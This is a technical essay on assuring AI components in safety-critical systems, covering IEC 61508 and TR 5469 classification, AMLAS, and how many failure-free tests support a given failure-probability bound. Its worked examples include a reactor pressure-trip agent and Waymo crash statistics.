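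The missing specification is a deeper problem. Developers turn to a trained model when they cannot write the rule down, as with recognising pedestrians, and the rest of the development process then has no complete specification to refer to. A rule that is easy to specify, such as "close the valve above the pressure limit", needs only a few lines of ordinary code, so a reactor's owner has little reason to use an agent for it.

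Conventional measures still apply to much of an AI system. The Bureau of Indian Standards describes a neural network whose lower layers of software are ordinary C++ libraries, which engineers can review under IEC 61508. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO 26262 to a conventional pre-processing component, even when it is part of an AI system, and applies ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification for AI in road vehicles, to the AI model itself.

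For the model itself, it helps to ask what the measures are meant to achieve. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, drew common principles from standards and good practice and proposed them as the core of any software safety justification. Engineers call them the 4+1 principles. Developers must:

- define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards;
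- preserve the intent of those requirements as they break them down into detail;
- show that the software satisfies the requirements;
- identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software.

The "+1" is that the confidence in all four should match the software's contribution to risk.

These principles make sense for a trained model even where the familiar techniques do not. A detector's test results mainly support the third principle, but they depend heavily on the second. During development, the requirement "brake only for real pedestrians" is turned into many thousands of labelled images. If the people labelling them mark figures on advertising posters as pedestrians, the data no longer match the intent of the requirement. If the same people label the test set, braking at posters will count as correct. The test score will look excellent, and only somebody who checks the labelling instructions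 against the safety requirement is likely to notice the error.

AMLAS, a method developed at the University of York for machine learning in autonomous systems, organises this kind of work. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes it as structured guidance for building an assurance case across the machine learning lifecycle. AMLAS has stages for assurance scope, the model's safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At the data stage, for example, a detector's developer has to argue that the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough. If there were few night scenes, the developer would have to add more or restrict the braking function to daylight. Verification tests should use data that the training team has not seen.

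AMLAS produces process evidence, which shows how people specified, built and checked a component. It also ties the safety argument to the system and its surroundings, so a detector with a good safety case for city streets needs a new case for motorways. However, AMLAS does not define how much of this evidence is enough for SC 2 or ASIL C. It is also hard to apply to an agent whose supplier discloses little about the model's training data, because the developer has almost nothing to present for the data stage.

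### AI in the standards

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has one entry on AI, in the table of techniques for software architecture. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) cites it as advice against AI at SIL 2 or above, on the grounds that AI may make it harder to achieve properties such as predictable behaviour and a verifiable design. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes the standard's description of the technique, which covers forecasting faults, correcting them and supporting maintenance. The entry is therefore about software that reconfigures a control system after a fault. This narrower reading is more convincing, and it means the entry does not ban a network that detects pedestrians. But this helps a developer little, because the network still has to meet the other software requirements, which assume a specification and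 a readable design.

TR 5469 offers a way to sort out how far those requirements can apply. It places AI technology in one of three classes:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review the technology under existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards do not fully suffice, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
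- **Class III:** existing standards do not suffice, and no known methods can secure the necessary properties.

Parts of one component can fall into different classes. In the C++ example, the libraries are class I, while the deep learning model they run is more likely class II or III. A narrow pressure-forecasting model with documented data and a known physical relationship to check against could plausibly reach class II. A general language model from a supplier who discloses little about its training should start in class III. The 5,000 clean runs alone do not change the class, which depends on whether methods exist to secure the required properties.

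The report also grades AI technology by how it is used. The examples in the right-hand column below apply its levels to the reactor.

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system and able to make automatic decisions | The agent decides when the trip acts |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A model diagnoses wear in the trip's valve |
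| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | A model helps to write the trip's code |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions by the function | A model helps to write a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The agent adjusts the reactor's set-points |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A chatbot answers staff questions on a separate network |

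TR 5469 gives a changed demand rate as an example of level C, which fits the set-point agent exactly. Its example table, which is only an illustration in an informative document, shows no adequate set of methods for class III technology at any level from A1 to C. Read literally, the table would leave a class III set-point agent without any accepted basis, even with a full SIL 2 trip backing it up. IEC 61508's rules for control systems outside the safety function are a firmer basis for that case. A footnote in TR 5469 limits levels A1 to C to models that have finished learning before use, so an agent that keeps learning from the plant fits only at level D.

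The drafts of IEC 61508's third edition use the same classes. According to the scope of Part 1 on BSI's consultation site, the standard applies to class I software. It applies to class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification still in development, and does not cover class III. According to a note, the concept of SIL can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier may therefore truthfully advertise that an agent runs on "SIL 3 hardware", but this is not evidence about the agent's decisions.

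The draft scope of Part 3 is worded differently. BSI's version lists classes I, II and III as covered and mentions TS 22440 only in a note, not as a condition for class II. This looks more like an editing error than a decision to admit class III, because the two drafts also give different clause numbers for the class definitions. The wording would be a poor basis for a safety case, especially as Part 3 can only be used with Parts 1 and 2.

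As of early December 2026, the third edition is close to publication but not yet in force, and TS 22440 is further behind. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first part of TS 22440 as requirements for use with the applicable functional safety standards. The second part gives guidance and the third gives examples. BSI says a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. The latest step recorded for the third part in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* is the close of comments on a committee draft, on 11 April 2026.

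The third edition may therefore appear before the specification it needs for class II. Until both are available, a developer with a class II component has to agree on the additional requirements with the assessor, and TR 5469 is the best published starting point. Today, an assessor would have good reason to reject a claim of "compliance with edition 3" for such a component.

### Whether systematic failures have a measurable probability

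Khlaaf argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and fails to uncover the design problems that cause systematic failures. One of Khlaaf's examples is a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly access a shared variable at the same time. No component has broken, so a hardware technique for finding broken components will miss it. Khlaaf considers such techniques even less suitable for machine learning, because of its scale and non-deterministic behaviour.

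Other safety standards also limit how software failures can be quantified. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes the American military standard MIL-STD-882E, which says the failure probability of a single software function "cannot be based on historical data". It also quotes the aviation standard DO-178C, which rejects quantifying software errors in the same way as random hardware failures. The paper still lists target failure rates from several standards, because designers need at least a rough idea of how reliable their systems must be.

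Ladkin and Littlewood point out that a safety function's SIL carries a reliability requirement, part of which applies to the software, yet IEC 61508 does not require a demonstration that the software meets its part. They call this an apparent oddity and think such demonstrations should be routine, although they know of very few.

The reactor trip's hardware failure probabilities add up to 0.0019, just inside the target of 0.002. If the agent's own failure probability could be as high as 0.0006, the total could reach 0.0025, above the target. Nobody would notice this from the standard's hardware calculation alone.

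A systematic failure can have a probability because the situations that trigger it arrive unpredictably. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that a component meets in use. If π(*x*) is the probability of demand *x* in that profile, and *f*(*x*) is the probability that the agent fails when it meets *x*, then

PFD of the agent = Σ π(*x*) × *f*(*x*), summed over all possible demands.

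For ordinary deterministic software, *f*(*x*) is always 0 or 1. It can fall in between for an agent whose answers vary, but the formula stays the same.

Suppose the agent always misreads the pressure when a replacement sensor reports in psi instead of bar. If this happens on one demand in 5,000, the fault contributes 0.0002 to the PFD. At another plant, where a tenth of the demands involve such sensors, the same fault contributes 0.1. The contribution depends on how often demands involve these sensors, as well as on the software.

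This answers the claim that systematic failures cannot have probabilities, but not Khlaaf's second objection. If one demand in 5,000 triggers a fault, 5,000 test runs have a 37% chance of missing it. A reviewer who compares the sensor's data sheet with the agent's instructions could find the fault in an afternoon, and the developer could then remove it. A test record with no failures can only support an upper bound on how often such faults are likely to cause failures.

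*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) argues for numerical targets specifically for data-driven components, because systematic faults are likely to remain in them after development, these faults add to the overall failure rate, and sophisticated methods exist for estimating how often they become active. These are good reasons to give the agent a share of the trip's total failure target.

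*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* goes further and would take that share from the budget for random failures, arguing that AI behaves probabilistically. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) also considers machine learning subject to random errors, and concludes that current software design standards do not apply to it. Reserving a share of the total is sensible, but treating the agent's mistakes as random hardware failures is dangerous. Engineers often add a second device to reduce the effect of random failures. If two copies of the agent failed independently, each with probability 0.0006, the probability of both failing would be 0.00000036. But both copies would misread the psi sensor on the same demand, so the second would add no protection against that fault.

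The other side of the dispute also assumes that more rigorous development leads to lower failure rates, and this assumption needs evidence. The draft of Part 1 bases its requirements for systematic faults on "experience and judgement from practical experience gained in industry", so going from meeting those requirements to claiming a figure such as 10⁻⁷ per hour is a matter of judgement.

Testing that judgement would require failure rates for comparable products developed to different levels. Such data are hard to gather because a product that really achieves SIL 3 in continuous operation has fewer than one dangerous failure per ten million hours. Industry has decades of experience with conventional software to support its judgement, but far less with AMLAS or the additional methods for class II. An assessor therefore has less reason to assume that following these methods will produce a particular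 failure rate.

Developers can also be wrong about their own designs. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had explicitly tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured the assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. A review of the developer's documents would probably have supported the mistaken belief.

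Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that statistical evaluation alone is rarely enough to establish adequate confidence, and that knowledge of the software's internal workings alone is rarely if ever enough. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) also reject testing alone as a basis for assurance. Relying on neither kind of evidence alone is the most defensible position for AI components. Khlaaf is right that a failure count does not explain a design fault or show that the requirements were right. But even a careful development process does not show how often the remaining faults will matter at a particular plant.

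For the reactor, an assessor should therefore want process evidence that the agent's requirements fit the hazard, that its data and instructions express those requirements, and that nobody can change the model or prompt without a new assessment. The assessor should also want a test record of how often the agent fails on the demands this reactor produces, including in ways its developers did not foresee. Even with 5,000 clean runs, an agent with no route to SC 2 cannot make the trip decision in a SIL 2 function. If the agent had a complete development file but no relevant test record, the assessor could not tell whether the trip's real failure probability was nearer 0.002 or 0.02.

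## Calculating how many failure-free tests a threshold needs

To support a claim that a component's failure probability is below *p* at 95% confidence, a developer needs about 3/*p* failure-free tests. A PFD of 0.01 takes 300 clean tests, and a PFH of 10⁻⁷ takes 30 million clean hours. The arithmetic is easy, and most mistakes come from the decisions that precede it. The developer has to make those decisions before testing starts, because anyone who makes them afterwards can fit them to the results. For the pressure agent, the steps are:

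1. Define the dangerous failure, for example "the agent has not sent the close command within ten seconds of the pressure passing the limit".
2. Define one demand, such as a single pressure excursion that the agent meets from a fresh start.
3. Choose the bound, which is the failure probability the test has to rule out, and the confidence level.
4. Fix the stopping rule, which sets the number of runs and what happens after a failure.
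5. Calculate the number of runs.

The definition of failure has to cover doing nothing. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) propose a test for controllers trained by trial and error that counts an episode as failed if the controller either breaks a safety limit or doesn't complete its task. With sensor noise added, one controller for a simulated walking robot had a safety violation rate of 0.0000 but failed its task in about 93% of episodes. A pressure agent that freezes during an excursion would also break no rule but leave the valve open.

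### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the agent fails with probability *p* on every demand, independently of the other demands (a condition that a real test record may not meet). Its chance of handling one demand correctly is 1 − *p*, and its chance of handling *n* demands in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A test with confidence level *C* gives an agent this bad a chance of at most 1 − *C* of passing:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

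Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of clean runs:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the number of failure-free runs needed is about 3/*p* at 95% confidence, 4.6/*p* at 99% and 1.2/*p* at 70%. Ruling out a failure probability of 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 299 runs by the exact formula and 300 by the approximation.

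Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more runs, but dividing the upper bound on the failure probability, *p*, by ten takes ten times as many.

The bound should come from the safety function's failure budget. In the reactor trip, the hardware accounts for 0.0019 of the permitted 0.002, which leaves 0.0001 for the agent. Supporting that figure takes about 30,000 failure-free runs, six times the 5,000 the developer has completed.

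### What the 500 clean runs support

The formula also works backwards. It produces the familiar bound of 0.006 for the 500 clean runs, since 1 − 0.05^(1/500) = 0.00597.

The result means that if the agent's probability of dangerous failure were 0.006 or higher on demands like those tested, it would have had at most a 5% chance of completing 500 runs without such a failure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) defines classical confidence this way. The 0.006 figure is an upper bound, not an estimate. The agent's true failure probability might be 0.005 or 0.00001, and the test can't distinguish between them.

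To say how likely it is that a particular agent's failure probability is below 0.006, an assessor needs both the test result and a justified belief about the agent from before the test. The test's 95% confidence is not that likelihood, although Ladkin and Littlewood come close to saying it is when they explain 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software has the required property. Suppose that 100 agents take the test, 99 of them with a failure probability of 0.0061 and one that is almost perfect. Four or five of the 99 would pass by luck, so most of the agents that passed would be worse than the bound.

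### Operating hours and the cost of a failure

For a function that works continuously, engineers count hours instead of demands. Dividing failures by hours gives a reasonable estimate after ten or more failures, but after none it gives a failure rate of zero, which nobody should believe. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains the formula that solves this problem, which uses the chi-squared distribution. To support a failure rate below λ after *f* failures, the operating time must be at least

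*T* = χ²(*C*; 2*f* + 2) ÷ 2λ

Here χ²(*C*; 2*f* + 2) is the value that a chi-squared variable with 2*f* + 2 degrees of freedom stays below with probability *C*. With no failures and 95% confidence it is 5.991, and half of that rounds to the familiar 3. The next table gives the number to divide by the target rate λ. The same numbers work for demands, with *p* in place of λ, as long as *p* is small.

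| Failures observed | 70% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 8.4 |

Demonstrating a PFH of 10⁻⁷ at 95% confidence takes 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years on one unit and 3.4 years on 1,000 units. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to 47 million hours, or 5.4 years on the same 1,000 units.

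If the pressure agent had failed once in its 500 runs, the bound would have risen from 0.006 to about 0.0095, still just below the SIL 2 limit of 0.01. Two failures would have raised it to about 0.0125, in the SIL 1 band.

### Why the published tables disagree

For SIL 2 in continuous operation, the same formula can require anywhere from 3 million to 46 million failure-free hours, depending on the failure rate and confidence level used. Annex D of IEC 61508-7, which gives guidance on evaluating software statistically, uses the strict end of each SIL band, so a SIL 2 claim must show a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) uses the lenient end, 10⁻⁶ per hour. Part 8 of ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence. ISO 26262 does not define SIL 2, so the table below applies that confidence level to the 10⁻⁷ rate, as Analog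 Devices does.

| Basis | Rate to rule out, per hour | Confidence | Failure-free hours | Time on 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladkin | 10⁻⁶ | 95% | 3 million | 4 months |
| Ladkin | 10⁻⁶ | 99% | 4.6 million | 6 months |
| ISO 26262-8 confidence level | 10⁻⁷ | 70% | 12 million | 16 months |
| IEC 61508-7 Annex D | 10⁻⁷ | 95% | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| IEC 61508-7 Annex D | 10⁻⁷ | 99% | 46 million | 5.3 years |

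The same disagreement decides whether the 500 clean runs are enough. At the lenient end of the SIL 2 band for low demand mode, 95% confidence takes 300 demands, and the agent passes. At the strict end it takes 3,000, and the agent fails. (Both sources contain slips that matter to anyone copying from them. Analog Devices divides 30 million by 10,000 and prints 30,000 demands instead of 3,000, and Ladkin's table for demands labels the rows for SIL 3 and SIL 4 as "SIL 1".)

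Analog Devices suggests a reason for the strict end. A component is only one part of a safety function, so it should use perhaps a tenth of the function's failure budget. This is persuasive for an AI component, because a model whose failure rate is just under 10⁻⁶ would use nearly all of the SIL 2 budget and leave almost nothing for the sensor and valve.

Engineers who have calculated a specific target can use it instead of either end of the SIL band. If a function needs a PFH of 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ and the component may use a tenth of it, they have to show that the component's PFH is below 5.3 × 10⁻⁸, which takes about 57 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence. The 30 million hours calculated from the strict end of the band would not be enough.

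At a 70% confidence level, a component whose failure rate is exactly at the limit passes three times out of ten. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components, which gives the same component an even chance of passing. Such levels may be tolerable for a part that follows decades of comparable products. An agent has no such history, so 95% is a more sensible minimum.

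### A step, a task or a shift

An agent's work has no obvious unit. Suppose the agent takes 20 steps, such as reading a sensor or calling a tool, to handle one pressure excursion, and handles ten test excursions in a simulated shift. The 500 clean runs are then 10,000 clean steps or 50 clean shifts, and the choice of unit moves the bound across three SIL bands.

| Unit counted | Clean units | 95% bound per unit | Low-demand band containing the number |
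|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 10,000 | 0.0003 | SIL 3 |
| Task (one excursion) | 500 | 0.006 | SIL 2 |
| Shift of ten tasks | 50 | 0.058 | SIL 1 |

A PFD is measured per demand on the safety function, and one demand occurs each time the vessel's pressure climbs too high. The task is therefore the right unit, and a developer who reports 0.0003 as the agent's PFD overstates its performance by a factor of 20. If the steps fail independently, converting the per-step figure to a per-task one gives 20 × 0.0003 = 0.006, so counting steps instead of tasks gives no advantage.

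Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, similarly consider a rate per flight more sensible than a rate per hour for aircraft, because safety-related failures of flight controls are most likely at take-off and landing. Twenty short flights expose the controls to far more danger than one long flight of the same total duration.

When software has memory, a single trial may have to cover several inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood treat everything software receives between resets as one input, because earlier inputs may affect how it handles later ones. If the pressure agent keeps notes throughout a shift of ten excursions, a wrong note from the first can spoil its response to the other nine. The 500 runs then count as only 50 independent trials, and without further argument the upper bound on the agent's probability of failure per excursion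 is 0.058.

The developer can easily fix this by resetting the agent to the same starting state before every excursion, both in the tests and at the plant. Each excursion can then count as one trial. In simulation, GS and colleagues start every episode from a fresh random state and count the whole episode as one trial.

### When to stop testing

The zero-failure rule assumes that the developer chose the number of runs in advance. GS and colleagues calculate that ruling out a failure probability of 0.05 at 90% confidence takes 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. They suggest adding episodes only while a pass still looks feasible. This is a reasonable way to save computing time, but the actual confidence is lower than stated unless the plan accounts for the extra chances to pass.

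For example, a developer wants to rule out a failure probability of 0.01 at 95% confidence. The developer plans to run 299 tests, continuing to 473 if there has been one failure and to 628 if there have been two. Each number is correct for a test of fixed length, but this plan gives the agent three chances to pass. An agent with a failure probability of exactly 0.01 therefore has about a 9% chance of passing instead of 5%. Ladkin and Littlewood point to published stopping rules that deal with this problem.

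A simpler solution is to fix both the number of runs and the number of failures allowed. An agent whose true failure probability is 0.001 passes 92% of the time with 473 runs and at most one failure allowed, but only 74% of the time with 299 runs and none allowed. A developer who is confident in the agent may well find the extra 174 runs worthwhile.

Testing several versions and reporting only the best one also gives a bad agent extra chances to pass. If a developer tries nine prompts, each with a failure probability of 0.006, there is a 37% chance that at least one will complete 500 runs without a failure. GS and colleagues face a similar problem when they test each controller under nine combinations of noise, and they divide the permitted error among the nine tests. For the nine prompts at 95% confidence, this raises the requirement from 3/*p* to about 5.2/*p* clean runs per prompt. The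 safety case should therefore list every version the developer tested, including those that failed.

Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix after a failure can make software less reliable by an unlimited amount, and that only a long period without failures provides confidence in the new version. If someone edits the pressure agent's prompt after a failure on run 400, the 399 failure-free runs are evidence only about the old version, and the count for the new one starts at zero.

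### Levels that testing cannot reach

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated the testing needed to demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years on one unit, or 114 years on 10,000 units. They called any system with a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour ultrareliable, a definition that covers the SIL 3 and SIL 4 bands for continuous operation.

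Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different method. Starting from complete ignorance about the software, they found that after *t* hours without a failure, it has an even chance of running for another *t* hours without one. An even chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and needs an even chance of surviving a million must, in effect, believe before testing starts that the software already has that chance.

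Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because the frequent faults show up early and the remaining ones become ever harder to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, a nearly twelvefold increase in total test time raised the mean time to failure less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated another program's trend to the required reliability and found that 23 faults would have to be removed, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to find.

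According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 3 of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating the software aspects of system safety at SIL 4, but Part 7 states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

Functions that act only on rare demands are a major exception. Butler and Finelli supposed that each test takes a tenth of a second. If the system receives ten inputs a second in operation, meeting their target would take 1.14 million years of testing, but if it receives one input a month, it would take 16 days. They excluded such slow systems from their main argument, which concerned real-time control.

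The pressure agent in its protective role is this kind of system. If a simulated excursion takes two minutes, the 30,000 runs for the reactor trip take 1,000 hours on one copy of the agent and ten hours on 100 copies. Even the strict end of SIL 4 in low demand mode, a PFD of 10⁻⁵, would take only 300,000 runs. This much computing is feasible, so the obstacles to such a claim are making the simulated excursions represent real ones and judging every outcome correctly. Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. People could inspect only a small sample of 300,000 runs, so the claim would depend heavily on an automatic checker.

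### What driverless fleets have changed

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure rule to cars in 2016. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing a 20% improvement on human drivers, with an 80% chance that the test detects it, would take the fleet 11 billion miles and about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

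The time depends on the size of the fleet. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has now covered nearly that distance. Loupia (2026) reported in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that its total was 271 million miles in September 2026, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the growth at about 50 million miles a quarter.

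For ordinary crashes, the evidence is already strong. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million Waymo miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That rate implies about 64 crashes, which puts the 95% upper bound at roughly 1.6 per million miles, far below the human rate. Crash rates differ between cities, however, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception.

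Waymo's own comparison over the longer distance shows 841 fewer crashes with injuries, an 82% reduction according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply roughly 185 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

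Deaths are harder to assess because they are rare. The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies, even in a crash caused by another driver, because the human figure includes all road deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. At its present pace, Waymo's fleet would pass 578 million miles about a year and a half after reaching 271 million.

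Demonstrating a 20% improvement would still take more than 50 years at that pace, because it needs 11 billion miles, but a large improvement is much easier to demonstrate. If deaths were 80% rarer than with human drivers, the fleet would have about an 87% chance of completing 578 million miles with two or fewer deaths. That result would show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate was below the human one. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion still holds for a new car before its release. A large fleet already on the road could now support a useful claim about deaths, as long as the cars and their software stay similar enough to pool the miles.

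At 25 miles per hour, the same 271 million miles take about 11 million hours. The strict end of SIL 2 requires 30 million hours without a failure, and the strict end of SIL 3 requires 300 million hours, or 7.5 billion miles. The crash rate of 1.28 per million miles is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is less than a third of the human rate but too high even for SIL 1.

Crashes are also the wrong event to count for a safety function. Crash counts include collisions that other drivers caused and omit every case where the car failed to detect a pedestrian who then stepped back in time. A developer using fleet data for a pedestrian detector would have to find and count those missed detections too.

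## Checking whether the test record supports the calculated figure

The formula for failure-free tests gives an upper bound on the failure probability, but the bound holds only if the tests meet certain conditions. A long clean record cannot by itself establish that they do, so Ladkin and Littlewood want any safety case that uses such a bound to document that its conditions hold. For an AI component, six conditions matter most.

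| Condition | How to check it | How a breach shows |
|---|---|---|
| Independent demands | Find out which tests share a scene, a template or a starting state | Errors come in clusters |
| Constant failure probability | Plot errors by month and by time since the last restart | Error counts vary more than chance allows |
| Same operational profile in test and use | Compare the mix of test demands with plant or fleet records | Demands appear in use that no test resembled |
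| Complete failure detection | Plant known failures and count how many the checker finds | A second reviewer finds failures in "clean" runs |
| Fixed version | Record the model, prompt, tools and settings for every run | The same tests give different results a month later |
| No hidden environmental dependence | Disturb things the component supposedly does not need | Results change with the server, network or location |

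### Independent demands and a constant failure probability

Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to run a continuous SIL 3 function on an existing operating system. Detailed logs show about 10⁸ hours without a failure, more than three times the 30 million hours needed to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The calculation assumes that every hour is equally risky, whatever happened before it. But an operating system's memory fills up and its counters advance, so its thousandth hour may differ from its first. Suppose operators restarted every machine in the logs within 1,000 hours, and the software counts milliseconds with a counter that overflows after 1,193 hours. The fault would never appear in the 10⁸ logged hours, but a plant that restarts its computers once a year would encounter it after about seven weeks.

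Ladkin and Littlewood therefore treat a whole run, from start-up to shutdown, as one trial. They doubt that even this supports the claim, because almost no sequence of inputs occurs twice and they think future use would have to contain exactly the sequences in the logs. That requirement is too strict, because a random sample supports conclusions about the rest of the same population, as an opinion poll does about voters who weren't asked. The client's difficulty is that nobody picked the logged runs at random from the runs of the new application.

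A restart may not clear everything either. Ladkin reports a colleague's observation that the Linux kernel leaves part of its memory uninitialised at start-up, to supply a seed for random numbers. An agent similarly keeps information from before a restart if the restart clears its conversation but not its stored notes or the data its tools have saved. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao consider independence reasonable when demands are rare and both the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they found that wrongly assuming independence sometimes makes little difference and sometimes leads to dangerously optimistic claims.

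Video frames are a much clearer breach. A detector that misses a cyclist in one frame will probably miss the same cyclist in the next. Survey researchers have a standard correction for such clusters, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to Kish's work in 1965. If *n* frames come in clips of *m* frames each, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a clip, then

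effective number of frames ≈ *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Suppose a pedestrian detector processes 100,000 frames without a failure, in 1,000 clips of 100 frames, and the correlation between frames in the same clip is 0.5. The frames are then equivalent to 100,000 ÷ 50.5, or about 2,000, independent frames, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.00003 to 0.0015 failures per frame.

This is an approximation. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the correction describes the variance of an average, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each clip has its own failure probability drawn from a beta distribution. Under that model, with the same correlation, the clean frames are equivalent to about 5,200 independent ones. If the detector instead fails only in a few bad clips, and on half the frames of each, 2,000 is almost exactly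 right. No other pattern with this correlation gives a noticeably lower number, so 2,000 is the safe choice for a developer who doesn't know how failures cluster.

Lengthening a clip adds little evidence. Under a formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a clip whose frames have a correlation of 0.5 counts as at most two independent frames, however many it contains. Counting whole scenes is simpler. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses 6,019 frames from 150 driving scenes, and resamples scenes instead of frames to estimate uncertainty. Resampling doesn't help when the record has no failures, because every resample has none either, but the developer can still count 150 trials instead of 6,019.

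Test prompts for language models cluster as well, because developers often generate them from a few templates. Kaur calculates that a correlation of only 0.1 within families of 25 prompts reduces the effective sample size to 29% of the number of prompts. Kaur also examines a published result for Anthropic's Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a harmful response. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and in one of the four cases about half the responses were harmful. The result supports a rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%, but nobody can calculate the rate per response, which is what users experience.

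Pan and colleagues demonstrate a useful check on the assumption of a constant failure probability, using 479 disengagements (exits from autonomous mode) of test cars in California. For each company, they fitted a rate per mile with a steady monthly trend, then divided the scatter of the monthly counts by the scatter expected from chance alone. A ratio near 1 supports the model. The ratio was 1.09 for Cruise and 1.12 for Zoox, but 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI. Waymo's cars seemed to be improving slightly, but when Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra scatter, they could not distinguish the trend from zero.

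Nobody can calculate such a ratio, or a correlation between failures, from a record without failures. The developer of an agent with such a record therefore has to apply both checks to lesser errors, such as close commands that arrived in time but later than usual.

### The same operational profile in test and use

Some critical software enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. In this mode it produces output for engineers and routinely fails to perform its critical function. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a client who relies on the operating history of such software to justify reusing it. The maintainers left the maintenance sessions out of that history because the sessions seemed irrelevant. The new application occasionally produces the combination by chance, and the software fails, although its inputs match the history in every other respect.

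Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that inputs must have the same distribution in future use as in the history. No developer can achieve this exactly, but they can calculate how much a difference could matter. If one demand in 1,000 is of a kind the tests never included, those demands alone could add 0.001 to the PFD. To claim a PFD of 0.0001 for the pressure agent, its developer needs good reason to believe that well under one demand in 10,000 is of an untested kind. A claim based on the operational profile does not cover deliberate misuse, because an attacker who knew the combination could send it on every demand.

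Rare conditions are a problem even when the tests include them. For example, an agent might fail with probability 10⁻⁴ in ordinary conditions and 10⁻² in rare ones, such as a pressure excursion during sensor maintenance.

| Share of rare conditions | From ordinary conditions | From rare conditions | Overall failure probability | Low-demand band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (tests) | 0.99 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | about 2 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
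| 10% (use) | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 × 10⁻⁴ | about 1.1 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |

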